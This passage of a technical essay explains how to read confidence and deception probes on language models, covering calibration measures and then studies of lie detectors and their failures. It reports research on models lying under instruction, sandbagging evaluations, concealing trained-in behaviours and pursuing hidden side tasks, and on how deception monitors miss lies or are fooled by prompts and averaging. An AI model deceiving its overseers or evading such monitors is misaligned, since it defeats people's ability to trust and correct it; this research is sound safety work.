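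The evidence supports a compressed, approximately logarithmic scale of magnitude, but not yet an interval scale. To test for an interval scale, researchers could repeat Zhu and colleagues' steering experiment and check whether every step of the same size multiplies the answer by the same factor, both when starting from 20 and when starting from 2,000.

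## Reading confidence from a probe

A model's "confidence" can refer to several quantities, which need different labels and tests. Researchers often use the word for the output of a logistic probe trained to predict whether the model's answers are correct. This output looks like a probability because it is a number between 0 and 1.

### Four quantities called confidence

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times, with some randomness in how it picks each word. It answers "Canberra" seven times and "Sydney" three times, and reports 90% confidence every time.

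| Quantity | Value here | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of one answer | 1 for "Canberra", 0 for "Sydney" | Checking that answer |
| Rate of correct answers | 0.7 | Sampling many answers and checking them all |
| Stated confidence | 0.9 | The number in the model's output |
| Degree of belief that the capital is Canberra | Unknown | None |

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, work out how the first two differ. Let s be the score for a question, C the correctness of one sampled answer (1 or 0), and μ the rate of correct answers. Then

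(s − μ)² = average of (s − C)² − μ(1 − μ)

In the example, a score of 0.7 matches the rate exactly, so the left side is 0. The same score has an average squared error of 0.21 when compared with single answers, which comes entirely from the randomness of the model's answers.

A probe that reads the activation before the model starts to answer gives one score per question, so it can track how often the model answers that question correctly but cannot separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones. A probe that reads a later activation could do both. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, using a logistic probe that reads the activation between the written reasoning and the final answer of Qwen3-14B, an open model. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650. They conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions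 the model can answer.

Correctness and belief differ when a model is consistently wrong. Xi and colleagues also gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. On questions where it settled on the same wrong option every time, only 4% of individual answers were correct, but the average probe reading was 0.67 and the average stated confidence was 0.89. A reading of 0.67 is far too high as an estimate of correctness, but it might be about right as a measure of belief, since a firm false belief should come with high confidence. We can't tell from the probe's training which of the two it measures, because the training labels record only correctness.

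### What a probability claim adds to order

Suppose a probe scores 100 answers at 0.9, 100 at 0.6 and 100 at 0.2, and the number of correct answers in each group is 90, 60 and 20, respectively. The scores match the observed frequencies, so they are calibrated. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04. The answers stay in the same order, but those with a score of 0.36 are right 60% of the time.

The usual measure of this mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort the answers into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, depends on both calibration and how well the scores separate correct from incorrect answers. Lower values are better for both ECE and the Brier score.

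| Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.163 |
| The same scores squared | 0.82 | 0.163 | 0.194 |
| 0.57 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.246 |

The last row gives every answer the same score, the overall share of correct answers. These scores are perfectly calibrated but can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so a low ECE means little without a measure of ranking.

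### Recalibration on labelled data

If a score has the right order but the wrong scale, labelled data can correct it. Isotonic regression, a common method, finds the non-decreasing function that best converts scores into observed frequencies. In the example it would turn 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04 back into 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. It can create ties but cannot otherwise change the order of the answers, so it does not make the score better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

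*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) reports that, on multiple-choice questions, the probability Qwen3-8B assigned to its chosen option had an ECE of 0.258. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE to 0.013, but the probability's AUROC was only 0.650. A probe on the model's neurons ranked answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.827, but its ECE after recalibration was higher, at 0.026. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore favor the option probability, even though it is the less informative score.

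Recalibration uses labeled examples to map a probe's scores to probabilities. Because this mapping comes from the labels, good calibration afterwards is no evidence that the model itself represents a probability. It does justify using the recalibrated score as a probability on similar data.

On different data, the correction can fail even if the score separates right from wrong equally well. Suppose a recalibrated score of 0.8 is accurate on a dataset where 73% of answers are correct, and we apply it to one where 27% are correct. Suppose also that correct answers have the same spread of scores in both datasets, and so do incorrect answers. The AUROC then stays the same. But the odds that an answer is correct change in proportion to the overall odds, which fall from 2.7 to 0.37:

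4 × 0.37 / 2.7 = 0.55

Odds of 0.55 correspond to a probability of about 0.35, so a score of 0.8 is now more than twice as high as it should be.

### Does a correlation of 0.80 show good calibration?

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models to solve problems without mentioning confidence. They sampled 50 answers per question and trained a ridge probe on the activation at the end of the prompt to predict the share of correct answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's readings correlated with this share at 0.80, and its R² on test data reached 0.55. They describe the information in the probe's direction as "well-calibrated".

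The correlation and the R² of 0.55 show that the probe's direction tracks how often the model is right, but not that its readings are calibrated. Correlation stays the same when all the readings are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive one. If the true rates for three questions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the readings are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the correlation is perfect, but the readings are too high by 0.2 on average. R² falls when the scale is wrong, but a value of 0.55 is compatible with good or bad calibration. For example, a probe that always returns the average rate is calibrated and has an R² of 0.

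Miao and Ungar apply isotonic regression to the readings before using them as probabilities. They then steer the model's stated confidence towards the recalibrated reading for each question. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced the expected calibration error of stated confidence from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. So the readings are useful after recalibration on labelled data, at least on problems of the same kind.

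The paper also claims that models encode stated confidence separately from accuracy. A second probe, fitted to activations from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating, predicted the model's rating with an R² of up to 0.85. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 at every layer.

Two probes can have nearly perpendicular weights and still give related readings. If two coordinates of an activation are always equal, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but give identical readings. Miao and Ungar recognise that single directions can mislead, and also compare ten-dimensional subspaces, which they find are about as far apart as random ones. But angles between subspaces have the same limitation. Correlating the two probes' readings on the same prompts would be a more direct test.

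Steering gives better evidence about what the second direction does. When a direction for stated confidence was added to Llama-3.1-8B's activations, increasing its strength from −0.75 to 0.75 raised the model's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86%. The direction therefore affects stated confidence, whether or not stated confidence is related to accuracy.

### Probes compared with stated confidence

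The choice of probe can affect calibration without affecting ranking. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). They compared several ways of combining activations from many tokens into one score. An attention probe takes a weighted average of the activations, with learned weights that depend on the activations. A covariance probe averages products of learned projections of each activation, so it isn't linear. Both ranked forecasts about equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident and the covariance probes were much better calibrated.

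Sarfati and colleagues then compared their best covariance probe with the model's stated confidence on 3,020 forecasts. The AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence, but the ECE was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were correct 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were correct 44% of the time. Because the two scores rank forecasts about equally well, recalibrating the stated confidence might remove much of the difference in ECE.

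In GLM-4.5-Air, a larger general-purpose model, an attention probe also ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.691. The advantage remained after excluding forecasts whose written reasoning already contained a probability, which the probe could have copied.

Comparisons like these often favour the probe, because it learns from labelled answers while the stated confidence comes straight from a prompt. For instance, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found that probes on five open models had a lower ECE than stated confidence, by 0.17 to 0.20 on factual and logical questions and by 0.01 to 0.06 in mathematics. Some of that improvement may come from the labels correcting the scale. The AUROC gains of 0.05 to 0.15 are stronger evidence that the activations contain more information than the stated number, since correcting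 the scale alone would not produce them.

Yang and colleagues make the comparison fairer by applying isotonic regression to stated confidence. They asked three models how likely they were to answer each question correctly, and compared the replies with the rate of correct answers over 100 samples. The middle three columns give Brier scores on TriviaQA. The last column shows how many times the probe beat recalibrated stated confidence across all seven datasets.

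| Model | Stated | Stated, recalibrated | Probe | Probe better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.110 | 7 of 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.116 | 5 of 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.103 | 0 of 7 |

For gpt-oss-20b, recalibrated stated confidence beat the probe on six datasets and tied with it on one. A probe is therefore not always a better source of confidence than the model's own statement, and we have to test each model to find out which is better.

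### Transfer to new datasets

Xi and colleagues trained their probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and applied it to other datasets without adjustment. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B. The first four datasets contain factual questions and the last contains mathematics problems.

| Dataset | Answers correct | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
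| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |
| MATH-500 | 94% | 0.045 | 0.398 |

The probe stayed calibrated even though accuracy fell from 73% on TriviaQA to 27% on EntityQuestions, so its readings must have fallen too, unlike the fixed spread of scores in the earlier example. Stated confidence was less robust, even after isotonic regression on TriviaQA reduced its ECE there to 0.013. Its average ECE on the other three factual datasets was 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe.

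On MATH-500 the probe's readings were useless as probabilities, although its AUROC was still 0.864. Stated confidence had a low ECE but an AUROC of only 0.638. Its ECE was low mainly because the model usually states high confidence and nearly all its answers were correct. The probe is therefore better for finding the few wrong answers.

Sarfati and colleagues found a milder version of this split on competition mathematics. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence and fitted a probe on easier problems. On the harder competition problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative score. But recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 compared with 0.143.

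Kale found a similar limit on transfer between subjects. The probes read activations from before the answer and learned to predict the output of a second probe that read activations from after it. They transferred to new datasets within factual recall, logic or mathematics, but did substantially worse across these subjects. Transfer to several sets of trivia questions is therefore weak evidence that a probe reads a general signal of confidence.

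### Adding up exclusive answers

The probabilities of statements that cannot both be true add up as lengths do, and we can test this without knowing which statements are true:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

A probe can rank every statement correctly and still fail this test. Suppose a model's degrees of belief about the capital of Australia are 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne, and a probe returns the squares of these numbers (0.36, 0.09 and 0.01).

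| Statement: the capital is ... | Degree of belief | Probe | Sum of the probe's readings for each city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.01 | |
| Sydney | 0.3 | 0.09 | |
| Sydney or Melbourne | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Canberra | 0.6 | 0.36 | |
| Canberra or Melbourne | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Canberra or Sydney | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The readings rise with the degree of belief throughout the table, but none of the three sums matches the reading for the combined statement. Taking the square root of each reading would make all three match. If the statements covered probabilities of every size, the square root would be the only increasing function that made the readings add up and gave certainty a score of 1. Additivity can therefore determine the spacing of a scale without labels for correctness, which recalibration requires.

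Sometimes no increasing function can convert a probe's readings into probabilities. Suppose a probe ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney" but "Canberra or Melbourne" below "Sydney or Melbourne". Its readings don't follow the order of any set of probabilities, because adding Melbourne's probability to both answers can't reverse their order.

Additivity and calibration are separate requirements. The degrees of belief in the table are additive, but they would be badly calibrated if the model were right about capitals only 20% of the time when its belief was 0.6. A probe that returns 0.5 for every statement in a set is calibrated if half of the statements are true, but it is not additive. Its readings for two mutually exclusive statements add up to 1, yet it returns 0.5 for the statement that one or the other is true.

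The test applies to scores for statements or for particular answers. It doesn't apply to a model's rate of correct answers, which is defined for a question as a whole. The scores must also be based on the same information, because a model could reasonably be 80% confident in one answer after one line of reasoning and 80% confident in another after a different one.

A probe trained on simple statements may also fail because it misreads any sentence containing "or", even if the model's beliefs are coherent. Researchers can check for this by swapping the order of the two options, which should leave the score unchanged, and by averaging over several wordings.

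Xi and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B's stated confidences in mutually exclusive answers to trivia questions summed to more than 2 on 33.3% of questions, although the true probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. They then trained the base version of the model on Qwen3-14B's own answers, replacing each stated confidence with the probe's reading. In the trained model, the share fell to 13.3%. The improvement is in the model's stated confidences, so the probe's readings for combined statements still need a separate test.

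### Four standards for belief

Even if a probe's readings are calibrated and add up, they may not measure what the model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for a representation to count as a belief, each a matter of degree.

| Standard | What it requires of a confidence probe |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good scores, by a measure such as the Brier score, on questions where the model should have true beliefs |
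| Coherence | Readings that obey the laws of probability and don't change when a sentence is reworded |
| Uniformity | The same readout works across subjects |
| Use | The model uses what the probe reads as a belief when it produces its output |

Coherence includes additivity, which can be tested even where nobody knows the answer. For example, the scores for the number of stars in the Milky Way being odd and being even should add up to 1. But Herrmann and Levinstein warn that coherence alone is too weak to identify beliefs, because many other structures satisfy it. One of their examples is truth in some other possible world. Suppose a probe gives a statement a score of 1 if it is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories and 0 if it is not. Of several exclusive statements about where Holmes lives, at most one is true in the stories, so the scores satisfy additivity. Passing the test shows that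 the scores behave like probabilities, but not that they are the model's degrees of belief.

The accuracy standard would exclude the Holmes probe, but not every rival. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled facts, and nearly all of those are easy to check online. A probe for "true and easy to check online" would therefore score about as well as a probe for truth. Uniformity helps to separate such rivals, because a property that coincides with truth on one dataset may not on another.

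By these standards, the evidence that confidence probes read beliefs is incomplete. The probes are fairly accurate on factual questions. Their uniformity is limited, since the TriviaQA probe could still rank mathematics answers by how likely they were to be correct, but its scores no longer matched the actual rates of correctness. AUROC and ECE, the main measures in these experiments, don't test coherence.

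The use standard, which is close to Harding's, requires editing the activations. Sarfati and colleagues came close to testing it when they added or removed news articles in the forecasting model's prompt. The probe's reading and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. This shows that both respond to the evidence, but the article may affect each separately. Miao and Ungar did edit activations, but along a direction for stated confidence. They set the steering strength from the accuracy probe's reading, which makes the stated number follow the probe, so their method doesn't show that the model itself uses that reading.

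### Which decisions need probabilities

Many practical uses of a confidence probe don't depend on whether it reads beliefs, and some don't require its scores to be probabilities. If a team has time to check 100 of 1,000 answers, it can check those with the lowest scores. Only the order of the scores matters here, so squaring them would give the same 100 answers.

However, the probe must correctly rank the items we want to compare. Xi and colleagues' probe ranks questions well but is much worse at ranking different answers to the same question. When they used it to choose the best of several answers, it did about as well as taking the most common one.

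A fixed threshold is more demanding. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100 and a check that always catches it costs $5. Releasing an answer without a check has an expected cost of

$100 × (1 − probability that the answer is correct)

so we should release it only if that probability is above 95%. If a probe returns squared probabilities, an answer with a 96% chance of being correct scores 0.92, and we would pay for an unnecessary check.

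Overconfidence costs more. If a check costs $10 instead, the threshold is 90%, so the forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 would pass. Their expected cost would appear to be $7 each, but only 70% of them were correct, so the actual cost would be about $30 each.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a high threshold is safe, because ECE averages over all scores. Suppose 5% of answers have scores averaging 0.97 but only 80% of them are correct, while every other score is perfectly calibrated. The ECE is less than 0.01, yet one in five answers above the threshold is wrong. Anyone who plans to use a 95% threshold should therefore measure accuracy near and above 0.95 on data similar to what they will apply it to.

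Planning repeated attempts requires a probability too, and it has to be the rate of correct answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability μ, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ

With μ = 0.3, at least one of four attempts succeeds 76% of the time. A probe that returned the square, 0.09, would predict 31%. Knowing whether a single answer was correct is a poor substitute for the rate, because it leads to a prediction of either 0 or 1. On MATH-500, with 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B, Yang and colleagues found a mean squared error of 0.013 for predictions from a probe for the rate and 0.154 for predictions from the known correctness of a single answer.

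## Reading deception from a probe

Researchers usually train deception probes on two classes of text, honest and deceptive, but then average and compare the scores as if the probe measured an amount of deception. We can't tell from the two labels what a score twice as high means, or even whether the higher of two scores belongs to the worse lie.

### Contrasting instructions

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Goldowsky-Dill's team inserts a true sentence, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's reply to two prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person.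 Because the reply is the same, any difference between the activations must come from the prompt.

The researchers discard the last five tokens of each reply, so that the remaining text ("The blue whale is the...") could still become either a truth or a falsehood. They then fit a logistic regression that predicts, from the activation at any one token, which prompt the model received. Its output is a log-odds:

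y = log [P(deceptive prompt) / P(honest prompt)]

A y of 0 means that the two prompts are equally likely, and a y of 2 means that the deceptive one is about 7.4 times as likely. The researchers score a new response by averaging y over its tokens, and they flag the response if the average exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold using answers to everyday requests in the Alpaca dataset, so that only 1% of ordinary responses should exceed it.

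The probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on an evaluation. This is impressive because those situations have little in common with sentences about whales.

The training data are true sentences that follow one of two prompts, so they contain no lies. Natarajan and colleagues argue that probes trained this way detect the intent to deceive. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens, and the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. But an instruction to pretend to be deceptive changes the role the model plays and what counts as following the instruction, as well as intent.

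### What "more deceptive" could mean

A probe's log-odds measures how strongly an activation indicates the deceptive class. It resembles a doctor's certainty about a diagnosis, which is separate from the severity of the illness. A doctor can be 99% sure that one patient has a mild infection and 60% sure that another has a severe one. "More deceptive" could also mean more intended, more false or more harmful, and these don't always agree.

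| Dealer's statement | Chance that it is deceptive | Size of falsehood | Intent | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It has done 99,000 km" (he has just checked) | 95% | 1,000 km | A casual fib | Paying slightly too much |
| "It has done 50,000 km" (he may have misread it) | 30% | 50,000 km | Perhaps none | Paying far too much |
| "It passed its last inspection" (the brakes have failed since) | 80% | None | A planned deception | A crash |

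The first statement is the most likely to be deceptive, the second is the furthest from the truth, and the third is the most deliberate and the most harmful.

Two ways of counting lies can give different results. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), a study of people who mixed lies into mostly true statements, women told an average of 5.26 lies and men 4.68. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference in the standardised number of lies was not.

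The orders sometimes agree. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) scored deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour separately, and found the two rose together in most models as the problems became harder. But difficulty could be raising both scores, so we can't assume they would agree on problems of equal difficulty.

Researchers therefore have to choose what a probe should detect. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for statements the model believes to be false, which excludes the dealer's third statement. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes it by training separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording.

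### Different probes for different lies

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether one probe could cover many kinds of deception. They wrote pairs of prompts for 16 kinds, such as bluffing, exaggeration and concealment, along with control pairs and other wordings of the basic contrast. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original prompts | 0.689 |
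| The single probe with the best average on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| The best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

A better general-purpose probe improved performance by only 0.032, while matching probes to datasets improved it by 0.108. Selection explains part of the second gain, because the best of many probes on a test will look better than it is. But when Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new test data for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the original probe for 12 of the 16 types, but it was among the top three for only 8. The probes therefore do specialise to some extent, although the types of deception overlap.

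These results are evidence against reading a probe's score as a single scale from less to more deceptive. If all the probes measured the same quantity, their scores should rise and fall together. The average correlation was 0.85 in one group, which includes the probes for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, but only 0.53 in another, which includes those for bluffing, concealment and overt lies. Which of two responses scores as more deceptive can therefore depend on the prompts used to train the probe.

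On questions where models were under pressure to lie about facts they knew, the original probe usually gave truthful answers higher deception scores than lies (AUROC 0.374). In one example, a model instructed to protect Boeing's reputation answered truthfully about the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

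These comparisons all use AUROC or correlations between probes, so they don't show whether equal differences in score mean equal differences in deception.

### Sarcasm, recital and translation

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on non-deceptive responses. One was the probe described above, and the other was trained on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues labelled every response honest, so any response a probe flagged as deceptive counted as a false positive.

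| Response from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games, counterfactuals, an actor reciting a lie | 87–100% |
| Translating a lie, paraphrasing a lie, posing as an alien | Below 36% |
| Posing as a medieval peasant | 4% for the instruction probe, 96% for the role-play probe |

An actor's recital and a paraphrase both repeat someone else's lie, but the probes flagged nearly all the recitals and far fewer of the paraphrases. The probes therefore can't be responding only to the content of the lie. Gupta and colleagues suggest that they react to role-play, false statements, or the topic of deception.

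The figures for the medieval peasant could mean that the two probes rank the same responses differently, or only that the role-play probe had a more lenient threshold, since its false-positive rate was higher on every test. We would need to compare the rankings of individual responses to find out. These rates also don't test the spacing of the scores, because they count only how many scores exceed the threshold.

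### Personas with false beliefs

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) label characters like the medieval peasant the opposite way. They had three models play 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its usual assistant, even if the persona would believe it. A probe that flags a medieval character's mistaken beliefs is therefore wrong by Gupta and colleagues' labels but right by these. Both choices are reasonable, because Gupta and colleagues care about the intent to mislead, while von Klinski and colleagues want to catch falsehoods that could harm users, whatever the reason for them. But we can't judge a probe built for one purpose with a test designed for the other.

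The dataset contains 8,916 responses, half of them true answers from the usual assistant and half false answers from a persona. At first each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the persona's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues then put both answers after the persona's prompt. In a further test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one obeyed it. For example, when the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

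The table gives the AUROC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B, and four of them are among the eight earlier probes that the study tested. One of the five, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), reads the activation where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied.

| Probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Wrong answer obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
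| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney and colleagues, follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instruction probe and the follow-up probe did worse than chance when both answers followed the same prompt, which means much of their earlier success came from detecting the prompt. In the last test, all four earlier probes usually scored the correct answer as the lie, because they had learned to associate honesty with following instructions.

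The new probe was trained on true and false statements, including cases where the prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer. This training separates truth from obedience, so the probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its result with the persona prompts is more informative because those personas were not in its training data.

The new probe is still linear, and better training data fixed much of the problem, so the earlier probes' failures don't rule out a single direction that separates lies from true answers in these tests. But a direction for "contradicts what the assistant would say" doesn't cover concealment or misleading truths, so it hasn't been shown that one direction captures deception in general. There may also be other confounds, since on Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' probe was nearly perfect on all three of the study's confounder tests but had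 an AUROC of only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt.

All the answers in this dataset are either true or false, so the study can't show whether a probe gives larger falsehoods higher scores, or how far apart those scores should be.

### Averaging over tokens

Suppose a probe gives the three tokens of response A log-odds of 0, 0 and 9, and those of response B log-odds of 4, 4 and 4. Which response the probe rates as more deceptive depends on how we combine the scores.

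| Summary | Response A | Response B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds | 3 | 4 | B |
| Average odds | 2,702 | 55 | A |
| Average probability | 0.67 | 0.98 | B |
| Highest log-odds | 9 | 4 | A |

Odds, log-odds and probabilities all rank the individual tokens in the same order, but the ranking of the responses depends on which of the three we average. We saw the same problem with the two boxes of minerals. Hand's exception doesn't apply here, because B has more tokens above 2 but A has more above 5.

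One argument for using log-odds is that adding them would be the correct way to combine evidence under Bayes' theorem if the two classes were equally common in training and each token gave independent evidence. The totals are 9 for A and 12 for B, which gives the same ranking as the average log-odds. But tokens aren't independent. Each activation contains information about earlier tokens, so adding the log-odds counts some evidence several times. The total and the average can also rank responses differently when their lengths differ. Ten tokens with log-odds of 2 have a higher total than three tokens with log-odds of 4, but a lower average. Even a correct total would only measure the evidence that a response is deceptive, not how deceptive it is.

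Scoring a response by its highest token score avoids diluting a short lie, but gives long responses more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each honest token has an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, an honest 100-token response triggers a false alarm about 10% of the time, and a 1,000-token response does so about 63% of the time.

### A falling average

A response's average probe score can fall even when the lie in it stays the same. Suppose a response has ten deceptive tokens that each score 6 and ten honest tokens that each score −2, for an average of 2. If the model adds 60 more honest tokens with the same score, the average falls to −1. Gupta and colleagues warn that averaging can dilute the signal from a deceptive passage in this way.

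The same mistake can happen with averages over many responses. Suppose a developer tests a model before and after extra training.

| | 10 lies | 90 honest answers | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | −1 | −0.6 |
| After | 4 | −3 | −2.3 |

The average falls, but the model lies just as often and the lies score higher than before. The developer should count the lies, or at least compare the whole distribution of scores. If deception has become less common, the share of responses with high scores should fall too.

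### Comparing models

A probe trained on one model usually doesn't work on another model's activations, so researchers fit a new probe for each model. Scores from different probes can then have different zeros and units. Natarajan and colleagues subtract each probe's median score on Alpaca responses, which gives the scores a common zero, but their units can still differ.

The unit of a probe's score depends partly on λ, the strength of the penalty on large weights. If a direction separates the two training classes perfectly, doubling the weights along it always improves the fit, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever. Perfect separation is easy when activations have thousands of coordinates and the training set is small. Two researchers who chose different values of λ could then find nearly the same direction but give the same response scores of 4 and 8. An average score of 8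 for one model and 4 for another is therefore no evidence that the first is more deceptive, let alone twice as deceptive.

Models can also differ in how they respond to an instruction to lie. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next token. Some instructions to state falsehoods changed this uncertainty, but whether it rose or fell depended on the model. The study averaged within each response before averaging across responses, because the GLM model's responses were three to five times as long as the other models' and would otherwise have counted for more.

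To use a probe to compare how often two models lie, we need to know its error rates on each model. If 10% of a model's responses were lies, a probe with a recall of 90% (the share of lies it flags) and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 9.9% of the responses. If the probe's recall on a second model were 50%, with the same false-positive rate, it would flag only 5.9% of that model's responses, even if the model lied equally often.

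### Moving a threshold to new data

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported 96% recall on a role-play test, at a threshold meant to give a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores a whole response by averaging its token scores. With the threshold set on response averages, recall fell to 73.2%.

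For example, suppose that of 100 ordinary responses, 98 have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. A threshold just above 0 flags only 0.1% of the tokens, well below the intended rate of 1%, but it flags 2% of the responses.

A threshold can also fail when the kind of lie changes. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide a behaviour or a belief and deny it when asked. The median AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method was 0.91 on models that lied because a prompt told them to, but 0.75 on the trained models. Balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but classifying answers with the threshold was little better than guessing, which gives 0.5.

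In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) applied a fixed cut-off of 0.5 to the probability from a logistic probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives results for the deeper of the two layers they tested.

| Lie | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.10 |
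| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The recall of 0.76 looks useful, but honest answers usually scored higher than these lies. We can even work out a minimum for the false-positive rate, f. AUROC counts every pair in which the lie scores higher than the honest answer, including all pairs with the lie above the cut-off and the honest answer below it. So

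0.76 × (1 − f) ≤ 0.31

which means that the cut-off must flag at least 59% of honest answers.

The labels for this test may be unreliable. When Cooney and colleagues checked another model's answers to the same kind of question, their automated reviewer disagreed with 34% of the lie labels. But random labelling errors would only move AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain a value of 0.31. In the last row the order is almost completely reversed, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

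### What an alarm needs

A probe can be good at flagging deceptive responses without measuring how deceptive they are. It only has to put responses on the right side of a cut-off, so its scores don't need to rank the lies correctly. The scores don't need a meaningful unit either, because applying the same increasing function to the scores and the cut-off flags the same responses.

A probe can also detect false claims using the activations of a model that didn't make them. Zhang and colleagues collected reports by Gemini models on everyday computer tasks, ran the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted linear probes to its activations. A probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. This result doesn't show how Gemini represents deception, but the probe could still help someone catch Gemini's false reports.

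Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The "weak hope" is that detectors will be one useful tool among many, even if they detect only something correlated with lying. The "strong hope" is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues judge the strong hope to be far out of reach of current methods. Neither hope requires measuring degrees of deception, because a model either holds a certain goal or does not.

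Hollinsworth and colleagues give the best evidence so far that probes can work as alarms. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on agents that sometimes had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each of an agent's steps, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model monitor that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

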